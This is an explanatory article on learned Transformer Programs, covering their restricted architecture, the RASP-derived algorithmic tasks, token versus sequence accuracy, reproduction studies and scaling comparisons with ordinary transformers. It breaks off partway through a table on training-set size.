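# How well learned Transformer Programs perform on algorithmic and language tasks

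## How a Transformer Program works and what it is tested on

A Transformer Program is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, restricted so that its trained weights convert exactly into Python code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed the design in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) to make trained networks easier to interpret. Researchers normally reverse-engineer a network after training, which takes a lot of manual work and tends to give only a partial account of how it arrives at its outputs. A Transformer Program is instead restricted before training, so whatever it learns can be read as a program. The restrictions could also limit how well it learns a task, so its performance has to be tested.

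### The ordinary transformer, and a language for describing it

A transformer turns each token in a sequence (a word, letter, digit or other symbol) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which also encodes the token's position. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention stage and a feed-forward stage.

Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head builds a query from each position and a key from each position, scores every query against every key, and gives each position a weighted average of the values held at the others, with the heaviest weights where query and key fit best. If x is the matrix of embeddings, one row per position, a head computes

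softmax( x W_Q (x W_K)ᵀ ) x W_V W_O

where the W's are learned matrices and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The feed-forward stage works on one position at a time and computes new numbers from the ones already there. Both stages add their results onto the embedding that came in. After the last layer a linear classifier turns each position's numbers into a score for every possible output, and the highest score wins.

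A standard Transformer is hard to interpret because every attention head adds its output to the same list of numbers. Two heads can change the same number, so no single number needs to have a stable meaning.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing these computations, with operations that correspond to parts of a transformer. Its `select` operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a comparison, and returns a grid of true and false values. For each query, `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "key less than query", the queries select one, two and three keys, and aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. `selector_width` counts how many keys each query selected. A RASP program can reverse a string in one line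 by having position i select position length − i − 1 and copy the token there. In "hey", position 0 selects position 2 and receives "y".

People write RASP programs by hand. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns them into the weights of a working transformer. Friedman and colleagues wanted to do the reverse and turn trained weights into a program that a person can read. An arbitrary transformer has no clear translation into RASP, so they restricted the transformers they trained.

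### The restrictions

The embedding in a Transformer Program consists of separate compartments, each holding one named variable. A categorical variable takes one of k values (k is its cardinality) and occupies k slots, with a 1 in the slot for its current value and 0 everywhere else. The input embedding holds two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each categorical head writes its result into a new compartment without overwriting any others, so a model with three layers of eight such heads ends with 2 + 3 × 8 = 26 categorical variables, or 208 slots when k is 8.

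A head may read exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A vector with a single 1 in it records each of these picks, and the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V do nothing except cut the chosen compartment out of the embedding. What the head does with query and key comes from its predicate, a k × k table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row. The row stands for a query value, and the column holding the 1 is the only key value that matches it. The scores are then

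S = x W_Q W_predicate (x W_K)ᵀ

which is the ordinary formula with one extra factor in the middle and almost all the freedom taken out of the other two. An entry of S is 1 if the query at that row matches the key at that column, and 0 if it does not.

In this invented example, one head processes the string "aabc" with a start marker in front, which makes five positions. Here k is 5, and the token values are, in order, start, a, b, c and d. The head reads `tokens` as both query and key, and `positions` as value. Its predicate pairs start with start, a with b, b with a, c with d, and d with d.

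Consider position 3, which holds a b. The factor x W_Q cuts out its token, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying by W_predicate picks the table's row for b, which is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the code for a. Multiplying by (x W_K)ᵀ compares that code with the token at every position and finds a at positions 1 and 2. The same steps at the other positions give this:

| Position | Token | Matching key value | Row of S | Position the head attends to | Sum of the row |
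|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | b | 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | a | b | 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | b | a | 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | c | d | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 (no match) | 0 |

A categorical head must attend to a single position, because an average of two symbols is not a symbol. This is called hard attention. When several keys match, the head takes the closest, which is why position 3 attends to 2 and not to 1. To do this, each score is multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 for an immediate neighbour to 1/N at distance N, where N is the sequence length. A position's score for itself is also multiplied by 1/N, so a head that matches a with a selects another a, if there is one, over the one it started from. When nothing matches, as at position 4, the head attends to the first token of the sequence. Since this head copies `positions`, its new variable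 is 0, 3, 3, 2, 0. In the extracted code, the head becomes a short chain of if-statements ("if the token is a, return whether the key is b") and a call to a library function that picks the closest match.

The last column of the table describes the other type of head, the numerical head. This head has the same sort of predicate but adds up a number over all matching positions, returning 0 if there are none. In the first layer the number is 1 at every position, so the head counts matches, much as `selector_width` does in RASP. In higher layers it can also add up the outputs of earlier numerical heads. Ordinary attention averages, so an ordinary transformer would need an attention head and a feed-forward layer together to do this. The restricted model therefore has counting built in, which is relevant to its results on counting tasks.

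Feed-forward layers become lookup tables. Each table takes two variables at one position, either both categorical or both numerical, and outputs one categorical value. With k = 8, a categorical table has 64 possible inputs, and the conversion to Python lists them all. The same listing works for numerical inputs because they are whole numbers with a known maximum, which is the longest input length for a first-layer count and the square of that length for a sum of such counts.

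The final classifier has a real-valued weight for every combination of variable, value and possible answer. It adds up the weights that apply and outputs the answer with the largest total. A numerical variable contributes its weight times its value. Suppose one categorical variable adds 2 to the score of answer A and 1 to that of answer B, and a count of 3 has weight 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The totals are 3.5 and 4, so the model outputs B. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe this design as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The resulting code thus specifies exactly which features the model computes, but the final decision is based on a weighted sum, and the weights are in a separate table beside the code.

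For language tasks, where the vocabulary has thousands of words, the model learns several categorical variables for each word instead of using the single `tokens` variable.

### Annealing, and three versions of one model

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, changes numbers in small steps, but the choices above are discrete, such as whether a head reads `tokens` or `positions`. There are also too many options to try them all, since a single head with k = 8 has 8⁸ possible predicates, nearly 17 million. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a model that uses a random mixture of the options for each choice. Each option has an adjustable score, and higher-scoring options tend to get larger shares of the mixture. A temperature controls how even the mixture is. Without the randomness, two options with scores 2 and 1 get shares of about 58% and 42% at temperature 3, while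 at temperature 0.01 the higher-scoring one gets almost everything. Training starts at temperature 3.0 and lowers it by a constant factor at each step until it reaches 0.01, so it is about 0.17 halfway through. This gradual sharpening of the mixture is called annealing. At the end, the procedure keeps the top-scoring option for each choice and discards the rest.

One training run therefore yields three things to test. The soft model is the network with its blended choices. The hard model is the same network after each choice has become discrete, with the classifier's weights still real numbers. The extracted program is the Python code. Friedman and colleagues describe the code as functionally identical to the discrete network it comes from, but the soft model may disagree with both, since a later part of the network may have come to rely on a blend that disappears when the choices become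 discrete. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) evaluates all three separately for this reason. Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting point, can also end with very different results, so the usual practice is to train five seeds and report the one that did best on a validation set.

### The tasks

Seven of the nine algorithmic tasks come from Weiss and colleagues, who used them to illustrate RASP. The other two, both versions of addition, come from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, in which Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues set out to reproduce the original results. In every task the model produces one output per input position, with padding or filler in the remaining positions when the answer is shorter than the input.

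| Task | Required output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | the input backwards | abbc | cbba |
| Sorting | the input in ascending order, repeats kept | cbab | abbc |
| Histogram | for each token, how often it occurs | [1,5,1,2] | [2,1,2,1] |
| Double histogram | for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does | [1,5,1,2] | [1,2,1,2] |
| Frequency ranking | the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, ties by first appearance | [0,1,1,2] | [1,0,2] |
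| Dyck-1 | a label for every prefix of a bracket string |()) | PTPTF |
| Dyck-2 | the same with two bracket types | ({})(} | PPPTPF |
| Addition | the digits of the sum | 19+22 | 41 |
| Addition with hints | the same, with a letter before each digit | a9+a9b9 | a1b0c8 |

Double histogram asks, for each token, how many distinct values occur as often as that token's value. In [1,5,1,2], 1 is the only value that occurs twice, so both 1s get the answer 1. The values 5 and 2 each occur once, so both get 2. Frequency ranking (Most-Freq in the original papers) requires counting values, ordering them by frequency, and breaking ties by which appeared first. In [0,1,1,2], 0 and 2 each occur once, so 0 comes before 2 because it appeared earlier.

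In the two Dyck tasks, the model labels each prefix of a bracket string T if it is balanced, P if it is incomplete but could still become balanced, and F if no continuation can balance it. The prefixes of "()())" are labeled P, T, P, T, F, since the last bracket has no opening bracket to match. Once a prefix is F, every longer one is F too. One task uses a single type of bracket and the other uses two. With two types, a closing bracket must also match the most recent bracket still open, so "([)" fails at its third symbol even though neither type has more closing than opening brackets. The model may attend only to earlier positions on these two tasks, but it sees the whole input on all the others. Random bracket strings become invalid so quickly that uniform sampling would produce mostly F labels, so half of the sampled strings start with a valid stretch.

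Addition is tested with hints because earlier work on ordinary transformers found that the formatting of numbers affects how well they add. The two studies that use hints define them slightly differently. Oosterlaar and colleagues describe letters that mark place value, so 31+456 becomes b3c1+a4b5c6 and the two tens digits share the letter b. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the letters restart from a in each number. In 9+99, the units digit of the first number and the tens digit of the second are therefore both marked a, which doesn't help line up the columns.

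All of these experiments are small. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens. In their main experiments, Friedman and colleagues cap sequences at 16 tokens for the Dyck tasks and 8 for the rest, with k set to the same number. These limits include start and end markers. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a histogram input has one to seven values drawn from six symbols, a sorting input has one to six values drawn from five, and the numbers to be added have one or two digits. An advantage of such small domains is that, for some tasks, a computer can run through every permitted input.

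### Two ways to count a right answer

Token accuracy is the share of scored output positions that are right. Sequence accuracy is the share of inputs whose whole output is right. Suppose a test has four inputs with five output positions each, and a model gets 18 of the 20 positions right. Its token accuracy is 90%, but its sequence accuracy is 50% if the two errors fall in different outputs and 75% if they fall in the same one. The gap widens as outputs get longer. A model that labels each of fifteen brackets correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole string right only about 86% of the time.

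The papers by Weiss and colleagues and by Friedman and colleagues report token accuracy. Lee and colleagues add sequence accuracy, arguing that a partly correct output does not solve the task, which seems right for sorting or addition. On frequency ranking and addition, token accuracy also gives a model credit for positions that hold no part of the answer, because the scoring code that Lee and colleagues inherited skips padding but counts the filler after a short answer.

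### What the restrictions may cost

Some of the limits of Transformer Programs follow from their components. Sorting in RASP uses a "less than" comparison, in which a query selects every smaller key. A predicate with a single 1 per row cannot express that, so the model has to build the comparison from several heads. A lookup table takes only two variables as input, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer takes the entire embedding, so a decision that depends on three or four variables at once needs a chain of tables. The classifier is of limited help here because it adds up a weight for each feature and has no term for two features occurring together. Hard attention is also weaker in theory than the graded attention of an ordinary transformer, although it is unclear how much that matters for inputs of eight or sixteen tokens.

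In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed several 1s per row of the predicate. The models scored about the same but were harder to understand.

The remaining possible cause is the search. Annealing has to choose one rule per head from millions of possibilities, and a wrong early choice in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Friedman and colleagues think the search is the main obstacle, more than any lack of expressive power, because for many of these tasks a person can write a perfectly accurate Transformer Program that training does not find.

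## Scores on short algorithmic problems

Friedman and colleagues ran the seven RASP tasks on sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. For each task they sampled 20,000 distinct inputs, using 16,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing between models and 2,000 for testing the chosen model. They tried two or three layers, four or eight attention heads per layer, and two or four lookup tables per layer, always splitting heads and tables evenly between categorical and numerical ones. They trained each of the eight combinations with five seeds, and for each task they report the score of one of the resulting 40 models.

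They also repeated the search with categorical parts only, so that no head could count.

| Task | Layers / heads / tables | Token accuracy (%) | Categorical only: layers / heads / tables | Token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 / 4 / 2 | 100.0 | 3 / 8 / 4 | 83.20 |
| Sorting | 3 / 8 / 4 | 99.83 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 99.99 |
| Reversal | 3 / 8 / 2 | 99.79 | 3 / 8 / 4 | 99.75 |
| Dyck-1 | 3 / 8 / 2 | 99.30 | 3 / 8 / 4 | 99.43 |
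| Dyck-2 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 99.09 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 99.17 |
| Double histogram | 3 / 4 / 2 | 98.40 | 2 / 8 / 2 | 55.89 |
| Frequency ranking | 3 / 8 / 4 | 75.69 | 3 / 8 / 4 | 64.13 |

With all parts available, the best models get at least 98% of output tokens right on every task except frequency ranking, where they get about 75% right.

The learned models are larger than the tasks require. A hand-written RASP solution for sorting or reversal needs two layers and one attention head, while the best learned models have three layers of eight heads. Even a learned model can be smaller, since a single layer of eight heads reached 100% on sorting when Oosterlaar and colleagues repeated the search with a wider grid. They also noticed that the one-layer histogram model in the 2023 table lies outside the grid that Friedman and colleagues describe, which starts at two layers. The two-head categorical-only sorting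 model lies outside it too. The actual search was therefore somewhat wider than described, and the number of runs behind each best score is uncertain.

The size of the test set and the number of possible inputs both limit what a high score proves. A perfect result on 2,000 test inputs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or one input in 670, and Lee and colleagues later found failing inputs for a histogram program with a perfect test score. By their account, a sorting or reversal input at this size has one to six values drawn from five symbols, which allows only 19,530 inputs. If Friedman and colleagues used the same inputs, they could not have sampled 20,000 different ones, and the training set must have covered a large share of the possible inputs. In that case, a good test score on these two tasks means that the model fills small gaps between examples it has seen.

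Removing the numerical parts lowers scores on the three tasks that depend on counting and leaves the other four about the same. The model still scores 83% on histogram without them because most counts are small at this length. In seven values drawn at random from six symbols, a given token occurs once or twice about 74% of the time. A categorical head can distinguish a count of 1 from larger counts because it attends to its own position only when no other position matches. Double histogram and frequency ranking compare counts with one another, so a rough guess at each count helps less.

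On the Dyck tasks, Transformer Programs score slightly higher without numerical heads than with them (99.43% against 99.30% for Dyck-1). This is more surprising, because the natural way to check brackets is to keep a running count of those still open. Strings of fifteen brackets are evidently short enough for pattern rules to give the right answer in nearly all cases.

Friedman and colleagues also report a smaller demonstration. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model must output the number that followed that letter earlier, or an "unknown" symbol if the letter is new. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A model with two layers and one categorical head in each had perfect accuracy on held-out sequences of up to ten tokens.

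### Token accuracy against whole answers

In 2026 Lee and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a wider search and added the two addition tasks. They trained 48 model sizes per task with five seeds each, for a total of 2,160 models across nine tasks. The sizes ranged from one to four layers, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 lookup tables per layer. They evaluated each model at the end of annealing, not at its best point during training. The table shows the best selected model for each task.

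The last column, added here for comparison, shows the sequence accuracy to expect if every position had the same chance of being right, independently of the others. It is the token accuracy raised to the power of the number of scored positions in the longest inputs. That number is six for sorting and reversal, seven for the counting tasks, fifteen for brackets, five for addition and nine for addition with hints.

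| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) | Expected with independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.8 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 90.7 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 89.4 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 27 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 24 |
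| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 45 |

Scoring whole outputs instead of individual tokens makes little difference for six of the nine tasks, but for the other three it changes the conclusion about how well the model performs. The frequency ranking model has 83% token accuracy but gets five out of six rankings wrong. The addition model has 75% token accuracy but almost never adds correctly.

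Much of this is expected because longer answers are less likely to be entirely correct. If each of seven tokens independently had a 0.83 chance of being correct, the chance of getting all seven right would be about 0.27. The actual figure also depends on how the errors are distributed. In double histogram they cluster, and on seven-token inputs a wrong answer would contain about four wrong tokens on average. That makes sense, because one misjudged frequency makes the answer wrong for every token that shares it. In Dyck-2, a model that misses the point where a string becomes invalid can go on to mislabel several later prefixes.

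On frequency ranking and addition, sequence accuracy is lower than independent errors would predict. This can happen when some positions are harder than others. Suppose five of the seven positions in a ranking were always right and the other two were each right 40% of the time. Token accuracy would then be 83% and sequence accuracy 16%, close to the measured pair, though this example doesn't show where the errors actually fall. The pattern is more extreme for addition. If all inputs had five scored positions, nearly every sum would have a mistake, but the average wrong answer would contain only about 1.3 errors. Shorter inputs don't explain the low sequence accuracy, since they would raise the accuracy expected from independent errors.

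The scoring rule widens the gap because, on frequency ranking and addition, it also counts the start markers that fill the positions left over after a short answer. For 19+22, the scored positions are the digits 4 and 1 and three markers, so a model that outputs 51 followed by three markers gets the sum wrong but scores 80%. Similarly, the correct output for [2,2,2,5,5,0,2] is the ranking [2,5,0] followed by four markers, and a model that outputs [2,0,5] followed by four markers gets five of the seven positions right.

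Counting these markers can lower sequence accuracy but never raise it, because a model that gets every rank right but one marker wrong fails the whole input. The inherited scorer gives 16.45%, so sequence accuracy on the ranks alone is higher, though probably not by much. Some later checks by Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the answer digits or the required ranks.

### Addition and two other added tasks

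Oosterlaar and colleagues, who introduced the addition tasks in 2024, ran their wider grid on addition with and without hints. As they added layers and heads, scores on plain addition overtook scores on addition with hints. They had expected the hints to help.

Before training, Lee and colleagues corrected two faults in the addition generator they had inherited. The generator treated each answer as one token instead of a sequence of digits, so a model could pick the sum from a list without having to make several output digits agree. It also limited the second number to one digit, although the task allows two, which removed 11,000 of the 12,100 possible inputs, including every case where both numbers have two digits. Scores from before and after the correction therefore can't be compared directly. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between their scores and earlier reports partly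 to the changed examples and partly to scoring.

On the corrected data, hints raise token accuracy from 75.12% to 91.52% and sequence accuracy from 2.73% to 39.66%. The token accuracies overstate the benefit because they also count the letters in the answer, some of which are trivial to predict, such as the "a" that starts every answer. The sequence accuracies don't have this problem, because a model with hints has to get more positions right. It is not obvious why hints help this much, since the version Lee and colleagues use doesn't line up the columns. One possibility is that a head can find the second digit of a number by looking for the letter "b", while that digit's position in the input changes with the length of the first number.

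*Reproduction Blog*, a 2024 course report by Sochirca, Pocheva and fellow students at Delft University of Technology, added two tasks. The first was to shift a string one place to the left, so that "abcd" becomes "bcda". A model trained with one layer, four heads and two lookup tables reached 100%. The second was run-length encoding, which replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and its count, so that "aaabcc" becomes "a3b1c2". A model of the same size scored 0.79.

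Sochirca and colleagues list accuracies of 100.0 for shifting and 0.79 for run-length encoding in the same table column, so 0.79 could be read as less than one percent. They presumably mean 79%, since they write that the model compresses strings effectively and give its accuracies as fractions in the appendix. That description still seems too generous. If this is token accuracy, as in the benchmark they were reproducing, most complete encodings could still be wrong. The task also fits the model awkwardly because a Transformer Program gives one output per input position, but an input without repeats doubles in length ("abcd" becomes "a1b1c1d1"). They do not explain how they handled this.

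### How well the scores reproduce

Several groups have repeated the 2023 experiments at the original model size. Sochirca and colleagues reran five of the tasks. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, proposed a modified architecture and reran the original as a baseline. Oosterlaar and colleagues trained models at the original size with five seeds, then searched their wider grid. The table gives the original architecture's token accuracy in each study, in percent.

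| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Oosterlaar and colleagues, published sizes | Oosterlaar and colleagues, wider grid | Sochirca and colleagues | Lai-Dang and colleagues, baseline | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.95 | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.89 | 99.99 | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.96 |
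| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.65 | 99.94 | not run | 99.69 | 99.89 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 99.22 | 99.64 | not run | 97.98 | 99.35 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 99.67 | 99.99 | 64.11 | 66.78 | 98.41 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 82.39 | 83.14 | 82.07 | 76.44 | 82.89 |

Learned programs do well on five of the seven tasks, with similar scores in every study. They do worse on frequency ranking, even on short inputs, where accuracy varies by a few points but stays between 75% and 83% in every study, including the two that searched models of up to four layers and sixteen heads.

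Scores on double histogram are either above 98% or in the mid-sixties. *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, a Princeton student paper by Menon and Beloglazov, reports 99.88% from a single seed, with a lower learning rate and less annealing than in the original set-up. That figure deserves little weight because the paper wrongly describes the task as joining the histograms of two slices of the input.

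Sochirca and colleagues suspected that Friedman and colleagues had tuned some setting without reporting it. Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 99.67% with the published model size, which is evidence against this. The amount of training data is another possible explanation, since Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task instead of 16,000. But when Sochirca and colleagues trained on data sets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples, the amount made no visible difference on the short version of double histogram, where all five scores fell between 63% and 68%.

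That leaves the random seed as the most likely cause, and the seed ranges that Lee and colleagues give support this. In their baseline, sequence accuracy on double histogram ranges from 32.0% to 97.5% across seeds. On seven-token inputs, a sequence accuracy of 32% is compatible with any token accuracy from 32% to about 90%, a range that includes the other two groups' low scores. Those scores are only about ten points above the 55.89% that Friedman and colleagues got without numerical (counting) heads, so the rest of the network makes little use of whatever the numerical heads compute.

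Sochirca and colleagues got low scores in all six runs at the short size, which is still odd. If half of all runs succeeded, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Success may be rarer than that, or all six runs may have used the same seed and so started from the same unlucky point. The two groups with low scores also have identical results for reversal (99.74%) and sorting (99.98%). Both may have run the public code with its default seed, in which case their low scores are closer to one piece of evidence than two. But their frequency-ranking scores differ by more than five points, so they can't have run exactly the same experiment.

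Reporting the best run explains how Friedman and colleagues could publish 98.40% on a task where others could not get past 67%. If each training run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, five seeds produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time, and 40 runs, the size of the 2023 grid, almost always do. With the 240 runs per task that Lee and colleagues trained, even p = 0.01 gives a 91% chance. The published maximum would look nearly the same in all these cases, but someone who trains a single model would succeed one time in five if p = 0.2 and one in a hundred if p = 0.01.

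Choosing the best run on validation inputs is sound because it keeps the test inputs out of the choice. A best score supports Friedman and colleagues' claim that their method can find accurate programs, but it is unsuitable for predicting how one more run will do or for comparing two training methods when one got more attempts.

The best run also depends on the measure used to choose it. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues chose the baseline model by token accuracy, and its sequence accuracy was 16.45%. Sequence accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 19.1% across the seeds, so at least one other model got more complete rankings right. Token accuracy varies much less between seeds. In a separate comparison with a slightly smaller model, five seeds trained on the standard data all had token accuracies between 80.90% and 82.40%. For addition with hints, sequence accuracy ranged from 24.0% to 39.7%.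 For plain addition, three of the five seeds got no complete answers right, so the 2.73% in the results table comes from one of the better runs.

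## The gap with ordinary transformers as inputs get longer

Friedman and colleagues report that ordinary transformers score higher than Transformer Programs on most of the algorithmic tasks, with a lead of more than 50 points in the hardest setting, which has longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Their abstract describes Transformer Programs as performing "on par with standard Transformers of comparable size", which fits the results on short inputs and language data.

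### The 2023 comparison

Friedman and colleagues start from the benchmark size, with sequences of at most 8 tokens and a vocabulary of 8. They then double the maximum length to 16, and finally double the vocabulary as well. At each size, they search over the number of layers and attention heads for both types of model and report the selected model's test accuracy.

They compare the two types of model in a bar chart and also list the Transformer Programs' token accuracies (%) for five tasks. The last column below is 100 minus the accuracy at the largest size, which is the most by which any model could beat the Transformer Program.

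| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 | Largest possible lead for another model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 99.96 | 99.93 | 0.07 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 83.27 | 97.39 | 2.61 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 95.73 | 81.81 | 18.19 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 74.54 | 49.14 | 50.86 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 64.66 | 48.19 | 51.81 |

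Both types of model get worse as the inputs grow, but the Transformer Programs get worse much faster. Ordinary transformers do better on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks. Friedman and colleagues suggest this may be because the numerical heads give Transformer Programs a built-in way to count. If the chart covers the same five tasks as the table, ordinary transformers do better on reversal, sorting and frequency ranking.

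Friedman and colleagues don't name the task with the gap of more than 50 points. If the chart shows the same scores as the last column of the table, Transformer Programs scored low enough for a gap that large only on reversal and frequency ranking. The ordinary transformer must then have scored above 98.19% on reversal or above 99.14% on frequency ranking. Reversal is the better guess, because it only requires moving each token to another position, while frequency ranking requires counting, ordering and tie-breaking.

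These are token accuracies, and the share of complete answers that are right is much lower at this length. A maximum length of 16 leaves room for 14 values between the start and end markers. If errors were independent, a sorting program with 81.81% token accuracy would get about 6% of 14-value lists completely right. A reversal program at 48.19% would almost never reverse a full-length string correctly, while an ordinary transformer at 98.19% would do so about 77% of the time.

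At the shortest input size, the abstract's claim that Transformer Programs perform "on par" with standard Transformers is close to guaranteed. The programs score at least 98.40% on four of the five tasks, so no other model could be more than 1.6 points ahead on any of those four. Only frequency ranking leaves room for a large lead, of up to 24 points. The language tasks also support the abstract, since the two types of model score within a few points of each other on most of them. In the introduction, Friedman and colleagues more cautiously claim "reasonable performance relative to standard Transformers", which describes the full set of results better. They also acknowledge limits in their conference slides, where they list better optimization methods and more expressive programs as the work needed for scaling up.

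### What changes between 8 and 16

Short inputs are an easy test partly because there are so few of them. At the benchmark size, sorting and reversal each have 19,530 possible inputs. Allowing up to 14 values from the same five symbols raises that to about 7.6 billion, so 16,000 training examples cover roughly one in 480,000. A model that has learned many local patterns can still do well at the smaller size, but at the larger one it needs a rule that generalizes to unseen strings.

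The search for a Transformer Program also gets harder as inputs get longer. Friedman and colleagues set the cardinality k to the larger of the vocabulary size and the maximum length. When k goes from 8 to 16, the number of possible predicates for one head grows from about 17 million to 16¹⁶ (about 18 quintillion), about a trillion times as many. The ordinary transformer's hidden dimension (the length of its embeddings) stays at 256, so its number of weights barely changes.

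The best Transformer Programs still score above 99% on both Dyck tasks with up to 16 tokens, so longer inputs alone don't make them fail. Those tasks have only three possible labels, and many mistakes in a string show up as a forbidden pair of neighbouring brackets. Reversal at the same length has no such shortcut, because each output depends on one specific position that changes with the length of the string.

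### What "comparable size" means

Friedman and colleagues don't define "comparable size". On the algorithmic tasks, it can only refer to layers and heads, since they search the same range of both for each type of model and almost everything else differs.

| | Transformer Program | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | named variables with k slots each | 256 unrestricted numbers |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
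| Batch size | 512 | 50 |
| Training length | 250 epochs | up to 100 epochs |
| Version tested | the discrete model at the end of annealing | the best epoch on validation inputs |

The ordinary transformer uses settings from Weiss and colleagues, who trained on sequences of up to 100 tokens, so a length of 16 is well within the range they intended.

In an ordinary transformer whose eight heads share a 256-number embedding evenly, as is usual, the four matrices of one head hold 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 weights. A Transformer Program head with k = 16 has 256 adjustable scores for its predicate, plus at most 54 for choosing which variables to read in a three-layer model with eight heads and four lookup tables per layer. The ordinary head therefore has about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. The same Transformer Program ends with a wider embedding, made up of 26 categorical variables of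 16 slots and 13 numerical variables, or 429 slots in total. But the 416 categorical slots hold only 26 symbols, so most of that width is empty.

The training schedules also favour the ordinary transformer in one respect. With 16,000 training examples, it can make 32,000 weight updates over 100 epochs. The Transformer Program trains for 250 epochs but makes only about 8,000 updates because its batches are much larger.

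The ordinary transformer also has the advantage of keeping its best epoch, which the Transformer Program can't easily do because there is no program to extract until annealing ends. Friedman and colleagues mention scoring the discrete model only when discussing named-entity recognition, but they describe the algorithmic scores as scores of programs, so they presumably scored the discrete model there too.

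Some differences favour the Transformer Program. Its search also covers the number of lookup tables, which makes eight combinations instead of four, and it has the counting heads. The comparison is still sensible for someone deciding whether to give up an ordinary transformer for a readable one, because each model gets the training that suits it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because the models also differ in capacity. Friedman and colleagues didn't try smaller hidden dimensions for the ordinary transformer on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if both models had the same number of weights.

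### The same sizes without retuning

The Delft students, Sochirca and colleagues, repeated the scaling experiment for Transformer Programs but not for ordinary transformers. At all three sizes, they used the numbers of layers, heads and lookup tables that the 2023 paper lists for short inputs, instead of searching again. The last column compares their score at the largest size with the score from the 2023 search.

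| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 | Difference from 2023 at the largest size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 | +6.28 |
| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 | −26.09 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 | +4.62 |
| Reversal | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 | −6.13 |

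The overall pattern is the same as in 2023. Histogram stays near 99.9% because each token only has to count the tokens equal to itself, which one numerical head can do at any length. Double histogram rises and falls with no relation to size, which fits its dependence on the random seed at the short size.

Repeating the search doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the fixed-size models did better than the 2023 ones on two tasks and worse on two. The sorting result is odd because the 2023 search also included the fixed size of three layers, eight heads and four lookup tables, with five seeds. The student run still beat the 2023 result by six points, which suggests that something else differed between the experiments, such as the code version or the data.

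Reversal loses 37 points when the length doubles, while sorting loses less than one. Doubling the vocabulary as well takes another 21 points from reversal and 11 from sorting. The longer length probably affects sorting so little because sorted lists are predictable when there are few symbols. With 14 values drawn at random from five symbols, the smallest symbol comes first in the sorted list about 96% of the time, so a model can mostly guess it from the position alone. A vocabulary of 16 leaves 13 symbols if it reserves the same special symbols, and the figure then falls to about 67%.

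Sochirca and colleagues saw the same decline on the training inputs. The programs often fail to fit even the data they were trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

### Whether more training data helps

Sochirca and colleagues also ran their data-set experiment, with 5,000 to 100,000 examples, on the two larger input sizes. The table gives token accuracy (%) for the cases where the longer inputs cause problems.

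| Examples | Reversal, vocabulary 8, length 16 | Reversal, vocabulary 16, length 16 | Sorting, vocabulary 16, length 16 | Frequency ranking, vocabulary 16, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 82.1 | 48.7 |
| 10,000 | 55.7 | 32.1 | 88.7 | 49.6 |
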